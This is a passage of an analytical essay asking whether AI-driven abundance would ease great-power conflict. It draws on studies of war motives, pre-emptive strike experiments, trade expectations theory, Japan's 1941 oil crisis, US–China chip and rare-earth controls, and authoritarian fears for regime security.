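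Wealth alone has not reliably brought rank either. Lebow multiplied each country's economic output by its population to get a rough measure of power. By that measure, Russia led from the early 1700s until the United States passed it in 1895, but contemporaries regarded France as the leading power until 1815, and then Britain. The measure gives population a lot of weight, so it probably overstates Russia's power. However, states that spent heavily on their armies and won wars did gain standing. Frederick the Great spent about three-quarters of Prussia's income on his army. Abundance would make such spending much easier to afford.

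States can start competing over rank even when each is content with the rank it has. William Wohlforth called this the "status dilemma" in a 2009 article, by analogy with the security dilemma. Each state might be satisfied if it knew that the other accepted its position, but neither can be sure. One builds a large fleet or hosts a grand summit to confirm its standing, the other takes this as a claim to superiority, and both begin to compete for a superiority that neither had sought.

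Wohlforth expects such competition to be worse when the ranking is unclear, and milder when one state leads in every respect. Rapid growth from AI could therefore intensify the competition or ease it. Two countries that kept overtaking each other would have constant reasons to dispute first place. A country that pulled far ahead might settle the ranking, though its lead would give others more reason to fear for their safety.

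States that seek honour may also respond less to risk. Drexler's argument relies partly on leaders seeing that they could lose a share of an enormous total if a grab failed. But Lebow argues that people have often won honour by accepting danger. In November 1918, Admiral Tirpitz and General Ludendorff wanted a last battle on German soil although they did not expect to win it. A larger possible loss might not have changed their minds.

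### Whether great wealth softens rivalry over rank

Drexler's example of billionaires with starships and poor people with orbital spacecraft suggests that great wealth could soften rivalry over rank, though he concedes that the wish for power over others would remain. The example works best for those already at the top, because a rising state that wants to be first gets no closer if everyone grows at the same rate. Lebow found that rising and dominant powers made up 33% of the years in his data but started 47% of the wars, so they were more likely than other states to start one.

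How much abundance helps depends on how strongly a government values rank compared with wealth. In the earlier calculation with u = −1/c, taking 90% of the total instead of half was worth an extra 0.89 before growth and 0.0009 after the total grew a thousandfold. Suppose that coming first is worth another 0.5 at any level of wealth. The same growth then reduces the whole temptation from 1.39 to about 0.50, a drop of 64%. If coming first is worth 5, the temptation falls from 5.89 to 5.00, a drop of only 15%, and further growth would not reduce it noticeably.

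A more hopeful possibility is that states find other ways to gain standing. Lebow says the European Union, Scandinavia, Canada, Japan and Brazil claim it through their wealth, their use of that wealth to help their own citizens and poorer countries, and their contributions to others. Abundance could pay for much more of this, along with science and space exploration. Competition would also ease if countries valued different achievements, since several could then consider themselves first.

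But this requires other states to respect those achievements. Lebow thought in 2013 that starting a war, even a successful one, no longer raised a state's standing, and he expected wars fought for standing to decline. Russia lost a good deal of standing in the West by invading Ukraine, as he would have predicted. The Russian government invaded either because it misjudged the reaction or because it cared about its standing with a different audience.

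### How much of greed abundance could reach

Abundance could plausibly remove most greed for income, energy and ordinary materials, as long as land doesn't limit growth and leaders accept the substitute. This would matter most for states that still live largely on land rents. In Lebow's count, however, wealth makes up only 7% of the motives for starting wars, and even generous recoding leaves it well below half. Even if Schweller is right that greedy states cause most major conflicts, this doesn't help Drexler's argument much, because most of their greed seems to have been for standing or particular places.

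Wealth could still help indirectly if states used it to buy what they wanted. The United States bought Louisiana from France in 1803 and Alaska from Russia in 1867, and in principle a rich country could pay a rival to give up a claim. But the same payment is worth less to a richer recipient. With u = −1/c, a state with 0.5 units gains 1 when its income doubles, so it would accept that payment for a claim it values at 0.1. A state with 500 units can never gain more than 0.002, however much it is offered, so it would keep the claim. Rivals for the same province would then have to offer something other than money, such as self-government for the people who live there, shared access to holy sites or formal recognition of each other's rank.

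## Experiments in which attack brings safety but no gain

Lebow had to infer the motives for war from histories, in which fear, ambition and greed are hard to tell apart. An experimenter can separate them by choosing the payoffs. If attacking a stranger always costs the attacker money, a player who cares only about money has no reason to attack except to avoid being attacked first. The experimenter can then take away the other player's ability to attack and see how many people attack anyway.

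A game in which attack brings safety but no gain resembles a world where abundance has made conquest worthless. If players left each other alone in such a game, removing the reward for conflict might be enough to bring peace.

### The pre-emptive strike game

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a simple game of this kind. Two anonymous players each receive 1,500 yen (about $15), and either can press a button within 60 seconds. If neither presses it, both keep all their money. If someone does, the first to press pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer strike back.

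Sixteen of 32 players pressed the button when both players in each pair had a working one, but only one of 26 did when the other player's button didn't work. Simunovic and her colleagues concluded that people attacked out of fear rather than spite, since a spiteful player would have had equal reason to attack in both versions.

The result is also relevant to rivalry over rank. A player with the only working button could have paid 100 yen to finish 900 yen ahead of the other player, and almost nobody chose to. But the players were anonymous strangers, so winning brought no recognition, which is much of what states seek from rank.

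With only 26 players, the true share who would attack a defenceless partner could be as high as about 20%. People may also be ashamed to harm someone who can't harm them, but feel free to attack when they can call it self-defence. In that case the comparison would overstate the role of fear.

Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) asked players about their motives in a replication, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*. They gave 176 Japanese students 1,000 yen each and reduced the victim's loss to 500 yen. Thirty-four students (19%) attacked. On a seven-point scale, attackers rated their worry that the other player would attack first at 5.5 on average, compared with 3.7 for the rest. Of the attackers, 17 said they would have been happier if both players had held back than if their own attack had succeeded, 12 would have been equally happy either way, and five preferred the successful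 attack.

So fear is a convincing explanation for about half of the attackers. The 12 who were indifferent may have needed little or no fear to attack. All of them answered after playing, and some may have been looking for a respectable reason for having attacked.

Hostility to outsiders doesn't seem to explain the attacks. The experimenters had grouped the students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the students attacked members of their own group and of the other group at exactly the same rate. In four experiments with a similar game, however, *Aggression, fast and slow* found that people attacked by default and could restrain the impulse toward members of their own group, but tended not to toward outsiders. Rival states also have much more history between them than the students' groups did.

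### Attack rates and the mistrust cutoff

These payoffs determine the mistrust cutoff, which here means the highest chance of being attacked at which a player who cares only about money should still hold back. In the original game, if both players are equally fast, pressing the button costs 100 yen against a peaceful partner and saves an average of 450 yen against one who attacks. The cutoff is therefore 100/(100 + 450), or about 18%.

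In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) ran a version in which 399 students played either alone or in groups of three that shared one button. Each person started with 500 yen and had five minutes to think alone or talk with the group. The attack rates for this experiment in the table below are calculated from its published test statistics.

| Game | Victim's loss | Cutoff | Share who attacked |
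|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first study | 1,000 of 1,500 yen | 18% | 50% |
| Simunovic and colleagues, second study | 1,000 of 1,500 yen | 18% | about 30% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 500 of 1,000 yen | 33% | 19% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one person against another | 400 of 500 yen | 40% | 42% |
| The same, group against group | 400 of 500 yen each | 40% | 44% |
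| The same, group against one person | 400 of 500 yen each | 40% | 72% |
| The same, one person against a group | 400 of 500 yen | 40% | 34% |

The 2013 experiment apparently met the two-type model's condition for peace, since only one player in 26 attacked without being under threat, well below the cutoff. Yet half of the players attacked. Because so many did, an attacker could expect about 1,175 yen and a peaceful player only 1,000. As in the model's bad equilibrium, players who attacked out of fear gave others good reason to fear attack.

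But everyone attacks in the model's bad equilibrium, and half of these players did not. They were more peaceful than their financial interest required. In the 2017 game, the attackers chose the less profitable option. Only 19% of players attacked, so an attacker could expect about 861 yen, compared with 904 for a player who held back.

Both errors occurred together when groups faced individuals. The groups attacked 72% of the time, although only 34% of the individuals did, which is below the cutoff. The other individuals held back, although they would have earned more on average by attacking. Mifune and colleagues had expected people to attack most when facing a group. They suggest that the groups may have felt more threatened because a group had three times as much to lose in total, or that the groups wrongly expected a lone opponent to panic.

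The attack rates don't follow the cutoffs closely either. The game with the highest cutoff should have been the safest, yet individuals in it attacked one another about twice as often as in the 2017 game. They may have paid more attention to the fact that a victim would be left with only 100 yen. That would fit the 2017 experimenters' suggestion that a smaller possible loss made their players less aggressive. But none of these studies varied the loss alone, and the games also differed in the money at stake and the time players had to think.

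### Arms, secrecy and trade

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, studied fear in a longer game. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can't retaliate. The researchers compared four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite, and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and less hostility where players trusted each other. In some conditions, up to 80% of participants deactivated the other player.

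In a later version with an arms race, *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) paired 228 Australian students for 13 rounds. Players could buy one "rocket" in each of the first 12 rounds for one Australian dollar, and they could pay $1.50 to strike in any round. A strike succeeded only if the attacker had more rockets. If the two players had the same number, a strike ruined both.

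Players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would neither strike nor arm. A strike in the last round costs $1.50 and earns nothing, so nobody should make one. That means nobody needs a rocket in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

| Version | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, each sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | $7.22 |
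| Equal start, rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | $7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | $2.43 |
| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | $3.27 |

In the first version, players struck only when they were ahead. In twelve pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round, so neither ever had an advantage, and none of these pairs fought. This agrees with Fearon's view that an assured ability to retaliate protects a state whatever its rival wants. But the protection was expensive, since each of these players spent $12 on weapons that nobody used.

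Hiding the rockets also kept the peace, because a player who couldn't count the other's rockets couldn't know when it was safe to strike. In 16 of the pairs one player was ahead at some point, but none of these players used the lead to attack. This complicates Drexler's proposal to build trust through transparency. Inspections would reassure a country's rival if they proved that the country had no means of attack, but might tempt the rival to strike if they revealed how weak the country's defences were.

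The version with trade is the closest of the four to abundance. In every round, the two players could divide $7 if they agreed on the shares within a minute. They nearly always split it equally, and each player's $3.50 was more than the best prize they could win separately. A strike ended the trade for good, so this version matches the earlier case in which only mutual peace brings the gain. As expected from the model, the share of pairs with a strike fell from 70% to 27%. Spending on rockets didn't fall, so players still paid to protect themselves even though they had good reason to keep the peace.

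Some players in the arms race may have struck for reasons other than fear. A player who expected to buy a rocket every round could save money by striking early, although that saving exists only because the players are afraid of each other. Three of the 13 strikes in the first version came in the last round, and two of the players who made them had been ahead earlier without striking. A player who is ahead in the last round is already safe, so these strikes look more like spite than fear.

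### Fear of a stronger rival later

Some states fear what a rival could demand once it grows stronger. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested this fear with a bargaining game in which the rising player can never attack. The two players divide ten tokens now and another ten later. The rising player proposes each division, and the declining player accepts or fights. Fighting costs each player five tokens, and the winner takes all 20. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning now but only a 30% chance later.

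Fighting at once is worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player (80% of 20, minus 5). The rising player can offer at most 10 now, and the declining player will later be too weak to enforce any promise about the second 10. So in theory the declining player always fights.

When Chinese students played this version, declining players fought immediately in 57% of rounds. When the chance of winning now was 70%, fighting was worth only nine tokens, so in theory a good enough offer should always have prevented it, but they still fought in 41% of these rounds. They also sometimes kept the peace when the theory predicted certain war.

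Their distrust was justified, because rising players in the first version offered an average of less than half a token out of ten in the second stage. Fighting fell to 44% when a rule made promises binding. Justen worried about the same kind of empty promise in deals to share the gains from AI. The game separates fear from greed less cleanly than the strike games do, because fighting early was also slightly more profitable than the best possible offer.

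### Attack and defence between groups

Groups, too, attack less when they have nothing to fear. Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2016), in *What makes people go to war?*, varied whether a group was on the offensive or defensive side of a conflict. People were willing to harm the other group to protect their own, and they attacked first if the other group posed a potential threat. When the experimenters removed the threat, the groups remained completely peaceful. The same pattern appeared in the 2013 game with one working button.

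A threat does not always make people more likely to strike first. It did not in the first of three group experiments reported in *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023), where people felt both intense fear and intense hope when the other side could attack. Hope may partly explain this result, since Nir Halevy, a researcher at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, found that a lack of hope predicted pre-emptive attacks more reliably than fear did.

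For comparison, *In-group defense, out-group aggression, and coordination failures in intergroup conflict* (De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which attackers could win money. Its 276 participants played in three-person groups, with each group of attackers facing a group of defenders. Everyone could contribute money to their group's fighting strength, and that money was lost whoever won. If the attackers contributed more than the defenders, they took whatever the defenders had left. Otherwise, all the players kept what they had not spent.

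The defenders contributed more, coordinated better and survived about 70% of attacks. De Dreu and colleagues take this as evidence that people organise more readily to protect their group than to take from another. The payoffs may explain part of the difference, since beaten defenders lost everything they had kept, while beaten attackers lost only what they had contributed. The attackers still spent real money trying to take money from strangers, so greed was weak in the strike games partly because there was nothing to take.

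### From students to governments

A laboratory can't reproduce what a government has at stake. The players were mostly students who risked a few dollars, and in the strike games they made a single decision about someone they would never knowingly meet again. Higher stakes could make people more careful about starting a fight, or more afraid of being attacked. Experience and communication probably matter too. In the bargaining game, declining players fought less often when they could exchange messages or faced the same partner in every round, and most rival governments can communicate and deal with each other repeatedly.

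Governments also decide through officials, advisers and armed forces. In experiments, groups of three attacked other groups about as often as individuals attacked each other, which suggests that a short discussion does little to calm fear. But a cabinet can spend months gathering information about its rival, and its members are held accountable for the result.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested Kydd's model with 321 participants who, unlike governments, were told the exact odds of facing a hostile partner. Even with this information, pairs who both wanted peace usually failed to achieve it when initial trust was low.

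The strike game also makes attack unusually attractive to a frightened player, because pressing a button completely disarms the other side for a small, known sum. A state that attacked a nuclear power could expect neither complete disarmament nor small, predictable losses, so the share of students who pressed the button is a poor guide to how often such states would go to war.

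## Fear of being cut off from resources and trade

Players in the strike games only had to fear an attack. A government may also fear that others will stop selling it oil, food or minerals, and it may seize land or sea lanes to protect its supplies. Jervis gives the example of Japan before the Second World War. No international authority can guarantee access to supplies, so a state may want to control its neighbours' oilfields even if it wants nothing else from them.

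Expansion of this kind often creates a need for more, because the state then has to defend what it took. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so he found a new region Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India.

An economy that could make its own substitutes for imports would have less reason to expand. But AI depends on chips and minerals that few countries supply, so states may come to fear being cut off from those instead.

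### Trade expectations theory

Liberal theorists argue that trade promotes peace because war would interrupt it. Realists answer that a country that depends on imports is vulnerable and may use force to reduce that dependence. The political scientist Dale Copeland tried to reconcile the two views in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). His trade expectations theory holds that dependence makes a great power peaceful when it expects trade to continue, and more willing to fight when it expects to lose access.

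Copeland defended the theory against three reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), using an example. A country without trade has a national income of 100. Trade raises this to 110. If the trade later stops, income falls to 85 rather than back to 100, because the economy has specialised and has to adjust. Liberals count the gain of 10 from trade, and realists count the loss of 15 from the original 100. Copeland counts the gap of 25 between 110 and 85 as the country's dependence.

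Suppose that a war to seize supplies of its own would leave this country with 95 on average (an invented figure). If the country thinks trade is 90% likely to continue, peace is worth 107.5, so war makes no sense. If it thinks the chance is only 10%, peace is worth 87.5, and war looks better. The two options are equal when the chance is 40%. The country is not greedy, since it would much rather have continued trade, worth 110, than conquest, worth 95.

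Current trade volume may therefore be a poor predictor of war. Copeland argues that Germany traded heavily between 1900 and 1914 but expected its rivals to shut it out. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little in the early 1970s, but the hope of more trade gave both a reason to cooperate. Expectations can also worsen through what Copeland calls a trade-security spiral. A state that fears for its supplies extends its military reach to protect them, its supplier takes this as a threat and restricts trade, and the restriction confirms the original fear.

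Gartzke argues that Copeland's theory isn't new because the older liberal account already covers it. In that account, the trade a state would lose deters it from war, whether or not that trade has begun. More practically, Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that Copeland doesn't trace expectations to objective features of the international system. Without that link, it is easier to attribute a past war to pessimistic expectations than to predict the next one.

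Copeland tested the theory on 40 periods of great-power crisis and war from 1790 to 1991. By his count, it at least partly explains 65% of them, compared with 28% for a realist theory in which states assume the worst and 7% for the liberal theory. This is hard to reconcile with Lebow's count, in which security made up only 18% of the motives for starting wars. Much of the difference may be because Copeland included crises that stopped short of war and assumed that leaders care only about national security.

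Benjamin Fordham, the most critical of the reviewers, objected that Copeland's sample consists of crises, wars and the periods leading up to them. It leaves out great powers that got along, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. If valuable trade helped keep them at peace, Copeland's method would miss it. His cases can show that fear of a cutoff has contributed to wars, but not how often such fear ends in war.

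### Japan's oil

Japan is the case Copeland studied in most detail. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) reports that Japan imported 90% of its oil and bought 75–80% of those imports from the United States, so roughly 70% of its oil came from a country that opposed its war in China. The United States produced 63% of the world's oil in 1940. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, produced 3% and was the only other convenient source big enough to meet Japan's needs.

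| Date | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 | Invades China | |
| January 1940 | | Withdraws from its trade treaty with Japan |
| July 1940 | | Bans sales of aviation fuel and some steel and scrap iron |
| September 1940 | Allies with Germany and Italy | Bans all sales of scrap iron |
| December 1940 – January 1941 | | Adds iron ore, steel and copper |
| July 1941 | Occupies southern Indochina | Freezes Japanese assets, which ends oil sales |
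| December 1941 | Attacks Pearl Harbor and Southeast Asia | |

The U.S. government had held back from an oil embargo for some time. According to a U.S. State Department document, it wanted above all to gain time because its armed forces were not ready for war in the Atlantic and the Pacific at once. Even in July 1941, Roosevelt did not intend to stop all oil shipments. He wanted to adjust the supply in response to Japan's behaviour, and he thought a complete embargo might drive Japan into the Dutch East Indies. But officials who favoured a harder line, including Dean Acheson, refused every application for the licences and payments Japan needed to buy oil. Roosevelt found out in August and let the embargo stand, for reasons that remain unclear. Japan could therefore have judged his intentions correctly in July and still have lost its oil.

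Japan had enough oil in storage for 18 to 24 months of normal use, but a major campaign would use it up much sooner. JACAR, a Japanese historical archive, notes a growing belief in the army that the country might run out of resources. On 6 September the head of the planning board, Teiichi Suzuki, told an imperial conference that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July even under strict rationing. Two months later, Prime Minister Hideki Tojo warned that Japan would become a "third-class nation" if it waited. The shrinking stock set a deadline, because by 1943 Japan would have no fuel for a war that it could still fight in 1941. According to Record, the attack on Pearl Harbor was a raid to protect the main operation, the conquest of Southeast Asia and its oil.

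All this fits trade expectations theory fairly well. Copeland adds that Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy and moved decisively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not lift the sanctions.

The rival interpretation is that Japan's earlier expansion caused the embargo. Record calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the war, and the United States imposed most of its restrictions in response to Japanese actions. Japan's campaign in China had also increased its dependence on American oil. The United States offered to restore trade if Japan left its alliance with Germany and withdrew from China and Indochina, so Japan could have had oil without a war if it had been willing to give up much of its empire.

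Japanese leaders had some reason to doubt that the demands would end there and feared having to leave Manchuria and Korea next. But they also valued the empire for its own sake. Yoshimichi Hara, president of the emperor's privy council, said that giving in would throw away the gains of Japan's earlier wars with China and Russia. Fordham points out that years of political assassinations had helped bring to power men who would rather fight a war they expected to lose than give up Japan's rank as a great power.

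Copeland's own account gives the rival reading some of its best support. He agrees that Japan was determined to attack somewhere, and that it would have used restored oil supplies to invade the Soviet Union. He argues that Roosevelt kept the sanctions partly to prevent this, since the Soviet army was needed against Hitler. If so, secure access to oil would have changed Japan's target but not kept it at peace. Japan looks like a mixed state. Its ambitions in Asia led to the embargo, and fear of running out of oil explains when and where it then attacked.

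If Japan could have made its own oil in 1941, it would have had little need to seize the Dutch East Indies. But the United States would also have lost its strongest way, short of war, to press Japan to leave China.

### When trade makes rivals arm less

Trade can affect how much rivals arm even if neither expects a cutoff. *Trading with the Enemy* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) models two countries that both claim some resource, such as an oilfield, and divide it according to how heavily each is armed. Trade makes each country bear part of the harm its arming does to the other, which it would otherwise ignore. If country A takes more of the oilfield, country B has less to produce with, so the goods A buys from B become scarcer and more expensive. Each country therefore has less reason to arm, whatever the other does.

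The model has two exceptions. If the countries hold very different mixes of resources, one may build a larger arsenal in response to its rival's smaller one. And if the rivals sell the same good to a third country instead of trading with each other, both arm more than they would without trade, because arming also raises the price they get for their exports.

In *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025), the two countries can also go to war. War destroys part of what they are fighting over and ends their trade, but the winner never has to arm against the loser again. Peace preserves the trade, but the countries may have to keep paying for weapons to bargain over the resource. Like the states in Fearon's model, they may fight to escape the cost of arming.

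If war is destructive enough, peace is stable in this model even when the countries gain almost nothing from trade. If they gain more, they can also do without weapons. If war is only moderately destructive, trade alone can keep the peace when each country makes things the other can't easily replace. If their products are similar, they can have peace only by staying armed. Even that may fail when they are about equally strong, because equals spend the most on weapons and so would save the most by fighting.

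Self-sufficiency would not necessarily bring peace. If AI let each of two rivals make whatever the other makes, neither would fear a cutoff, but each would also lose less trade by going to war. In Copeland's example, a country that could earn as much without imports as with them would have nothing to fear from its supplier, and its supplier would have no hold over it. Jervis thought the safest arrangement was one in which a state suffers little if another cheats it but loses a lot if cooperation ends for good. A completely self-sufficient state would suffer little in either case. That is an improvement if the state wants only safety, but a greedy state would have less reason to hold back.

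### How fast a country can replace what it loses

Abundance would reduce the fear of a cutoff mainly by making a cutoff less harmful. As with the mistrust cutoff, multiplying all of Copeland's figures by ten would leave the break-even point at 40%. But if substitutes limited the fall from the original income to 98 instead of 85, peace would beat a war worth 95 even if the country was certain to lose its trade.

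Many of the things states have fought over have substitutes, at a price. With enough cheap electricity, a country can make liquid fuel from water and carbon dioxide, turn seawater into fresh water and extract metals from poor ores. Industrial countries have replaced lost imports quickly in the past. When Japan captured most of the world's rubber plantations in 1942, the United States built a synthetic rubber industry within about three years. But a substitute is useful to a frightened government only if it is available before the stockpile runs out. Japan had less than three years in 1941, and the factories that could have made enough synthetic fuel for its navy had not yet been built.

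Patrick Shea, another of Copeland's reviewers, argued that cutoffs are less frightening than the theory implies because a country can adapt and recover from 85 to 100. Copeland replied that this might take five years, by which time its neighbours might have reached 115, 120 and 130. Rapid growth from AI would strengthen his reply. A country that doesn't grow for five years ends up 14% behind its rivals if they grow by 3% a year, and 73% behind if they grow by 30% a year.

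AI might also help engineers find substitutes sooner. But if rivals grow at 30% a year, the country would have to recover in about seven months to fall no further behind than it would in five years in a slow-growing world. Abundance therefore makes cutoffs less frightening only if AI speeds up adaptation more than it speeds up everyone else's growth.

### Chips and rare earths

The United States and China can each cut off something the other's industry needs. China has cheap energy and a vast manufacturing base but depends on foreign designs for the best AI chips. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that only a few companies can make such chips, which need special memory that is also scarce.

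In 2022 the United States began to require licences for selling certain advanced chips to China. It relaxed this in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 model to approved Chinese customers and pay a quarter of the proceeds to the American government. Less than a year later it tightened the controls again. Chinese companies that could not buy the best Nvidia chips had been renting time on them in other countries, and TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* describes a new rule that blocked this. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Trump was due to visit China that week, and Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that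 American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response.

China's main leverage comes from rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of these metals, including two that are critical for the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In October 2025 China announced controls on five more and for the first time extended its rules to goods that other countries make with Chinese rare earths.

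China suspended the October controls for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027. The April licences remain in force. China has also suspended until 27 January 2027 a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it still refuses to supply American military users. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the suspension of this ban a sign of goodwill.

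An American manufacturer might see less goodwill in a promise that lasts two months. Trade in these materials continues, but each government has shown the other that it could stop the trade at short notice, which is dangerous according to Copeland's theory. So far the controls have led to bargaining rather than fighting, perhaps because each side can retaliate. But both are looking for ways to do without the other, and each success will make the threat of retaliation a weaker deterrent.

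Neither country can end its dependence quickly. Advanced chips are extremely hard to make and need very sophisticated equipment, according to ABC News, so cheap power alone would not let China replace the chips it cannot buy.

America's problem with rare earths may be easier to solve in principle. Factories can't make the metals, but China's control over their supply comes largely from refining, and other countries could build refineries if AI made energy, machinery and skilled work cheap.

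Fear of losing chips is also less likely to lead to conquest than fear of losing oil. Japan could expect captured oil wells to keep producing. A captured chip factory would soon need foreign tools, materials and engineers, so seizing one might gain a country very little. But a country that expected to be permanently cut off from chips might want to destroy a factory that supplied its rival. Garfinkel and Syropoulos also cite a model by Bonfatti and O'Rourke in which a leading country can block the imports its rival needs for weapons, and the rival's growing dependence on those imports can lead it to attack first.

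### Abundance that a rival can switch off

A country may become rich through AI without controlling the source of its wealth. How exposed it is depends on what it imports.

| Source of AI abundance | What a foreign government could stop | How soon it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign model used over the internet | The whole service | At once |
| Rented chips in another country | Access to the chips | At once |
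| Imported chips in the country's own data centres | Replacements and expansion | Over several years |
| Downloaded copies of a foreign model | Later versions | Gradually, as the copies fall behind |
| Chips made at home with imported materials | The materials | When stockpiles run out |
| Models, chips, energy and materials all from home | Nothing, without sabotage or attack | – |

Copeland's measure of dependence can be misleading here. Suppose a foreign AI service raises a country's income from 100 to 1,000, and losing it would reduce income to 85. The country's dependence is 915, the difference between the last two figures. A second country also starts at 100 and rises to 1,000, but its own weaker AI systems would keep its income at 600 without foreign supplies. Its dependence is 400, sixteen times that of the country in Copeland's original example. But even if it lost those supplies,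 its income would be six times what it was before AI, so it would have no economic reason to risk a war for survival.

The second country might still worry about power. If its rival stayed at 1,000, a cutoff would leave it with 60% of the rival's income, and the gap could grow as the rival's AI improved. Home production can keep a country from poverty but may not keep it from falling behind. A secure nuclear arsenal would make the gap easier to tolerate, for the reasons Fearon gives, but a country without one would have reason to worry even if its people lived very well.

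The same distinction matters for proposals to share the gains from AI. Cheap access to a leading country's best models would do little to calm a frightened rival, because the leader could withdraw it in a crisis. Handing over the models and enough chips to run them would remove that worry, but the leader could not take them back if the rival turned out to be greedy. Large stockpiles on both sides might be a reasonable compromise for chips and minerals. A country with two years' supply does not have to respond to a cutoff at once, but it still has a strong reason to restore trade before the supply runs out.

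## Authoritarian governments' fear of losing power at home

A country that makes its own chips, energy and AI models has little to fear from a cutoff of foreign supplies, and a secure nuclear arsenal can protect it from invasion. But its rulers may still fear that their own people will overthrow them. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, and these did not keep the Communist Party in power.

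Regime security is the safety of a government's hold on power at home, as distinct from the safety of the country. Foreigners can threaten it without military force. They can fund a ruler's opponents, broadcast news he wants to hide, or draw his people towards foreign economies. They can also threaten it simply by living so well that his people ask why their own lives are worse.

This fear does not fit neatly under either greed or security-seeking. A ruler who wants only to stay in office may have no interest in other countries' land or wealth. But he may not feel safe until neighbouring democracies fail and exiles stop criticising him, and to his neighbours that looks like greed for ideological influence. Robert Person and Michael McFaul argued in 2022 that Putin feared a successful democracy in Ukraine, which Russians might want to copy, more than he feared NATO. If they are right, fear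 helped cause the invasion, but no guarantee of Russia's borders would have removed that fear.

### The internal side of the security dilemma

*Catalyzing conflict* (Krickovic, 2016) extends the security dilemma to this fear. A government that lacks legitimacy at home sees real or imagined foreign interference in its domestic problems as a threat to its survival. When it acts to protect itself, other governments may feel threatened and react in turn. If the frightened government is as powerful as China's or Russia's, the result is competition between great powers.

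Russia's quarrel with Hillary Clinton roughly followed this pattern. When Russians protested against a rigged parliamentary election in December 2011, Putin said that Clinton, then the American secretary of state, had given the protesters a signal. Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, when she ran for president. American intelligence agencies concluded that Putin probably wanted to discredit her partly because he blamed her for the protests. Many Americans saw the interference as an unprovoked attack on their democracy.

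In an ordinary security dilemma, a state can calm its rival by showing that its forces are defensive. According to Reilly (2016), in *Article Review 61*, Krickovic doubts that such measures work well when a government fears losing power at home, because that fear comes largely from the state's own weaknesses. China and Russia both have problems that no foreign government can fix. Both have large ethnic and religious minorities, some of whom want independence, and the Chinese government's legitimacy has come to depend on rapid economic growth.

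Western countries can also frighten such governments without doing anything, because people living under those governments can compare their lives with life in the West. If AI made the democracies many times richer, that comparison could become more threatening to a poorer autocracy.

Krickovic uses the theory to explain why China sided with Russia over Crimea in 2014, although China has separatist movements and normally defends territorial sovereignty. He thinks China wanted to balance American power, largely because its leaders believed that Western support for democracy endangered their rule. A government that felt secure at home might also have sided with Russia to weaken a stronger rival, so the case doesn't show how much regime security mattered.

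### What Chinese and Russian leaders have written and said

The Chinese Communist Party described its fears in an internal notice of April 2013, known as Document No. 9. ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) provides a translation. The notice lists seven dangerous trends:

- Western constitutional democracy
- "universal values"
- civil society
- neoliberal economics
- Western ideas about journalism
- "historical nihilism", meaning criticism of the party's past
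- doubts about whether China's market reforms are still socialist

The party office that issued the notice accused Western embassies, media and non-governmental organisations in China of spreading Western ideas and cultivating "anti-government forces". It expected Western hostility to continue as long as the party ruled. On this view, only the end of party rule would satisfy the West, which leaves very little room for reassurance.

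The notice also partly blamed the appeal of Western values on the West's long dominance in economics, military affairs, science and technology. A large Western lead in AI would add to that dominance.

Economic growth had not removed the fear. Income per person in China had grown more than tenfold since 1980, yet the notice warned that failure in either the economy or ideology could cause "major disorder". Buckley (2013) reported that party leaders felt vulnerable to an economic slowdown, public anger about corruption and liberals impatient for change.

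A year later Xi Jinping introduced his "comprehensive national security" concept. He listed eleven fields of security, including military, economic, cultural and ecological, and called political security the foundation. In official usage, political security means above all the party's leadership and the socialist system. A state that defines its security this way can't separate it from the security of its government.

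Russian and Chinese leaders blame the West for what they call "colour revolutions", uprisings such as those that removed governments in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004. Putin told his security council in November 2014 that these revolutions were a lesson and a warning, and that Russia must do everything necessary to prevent one. In a joint statement in February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian and Chinese governments opposed colour revolutions and promised to cooperate more closely against outside interference.

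### Whether rulers exaggerate the danger

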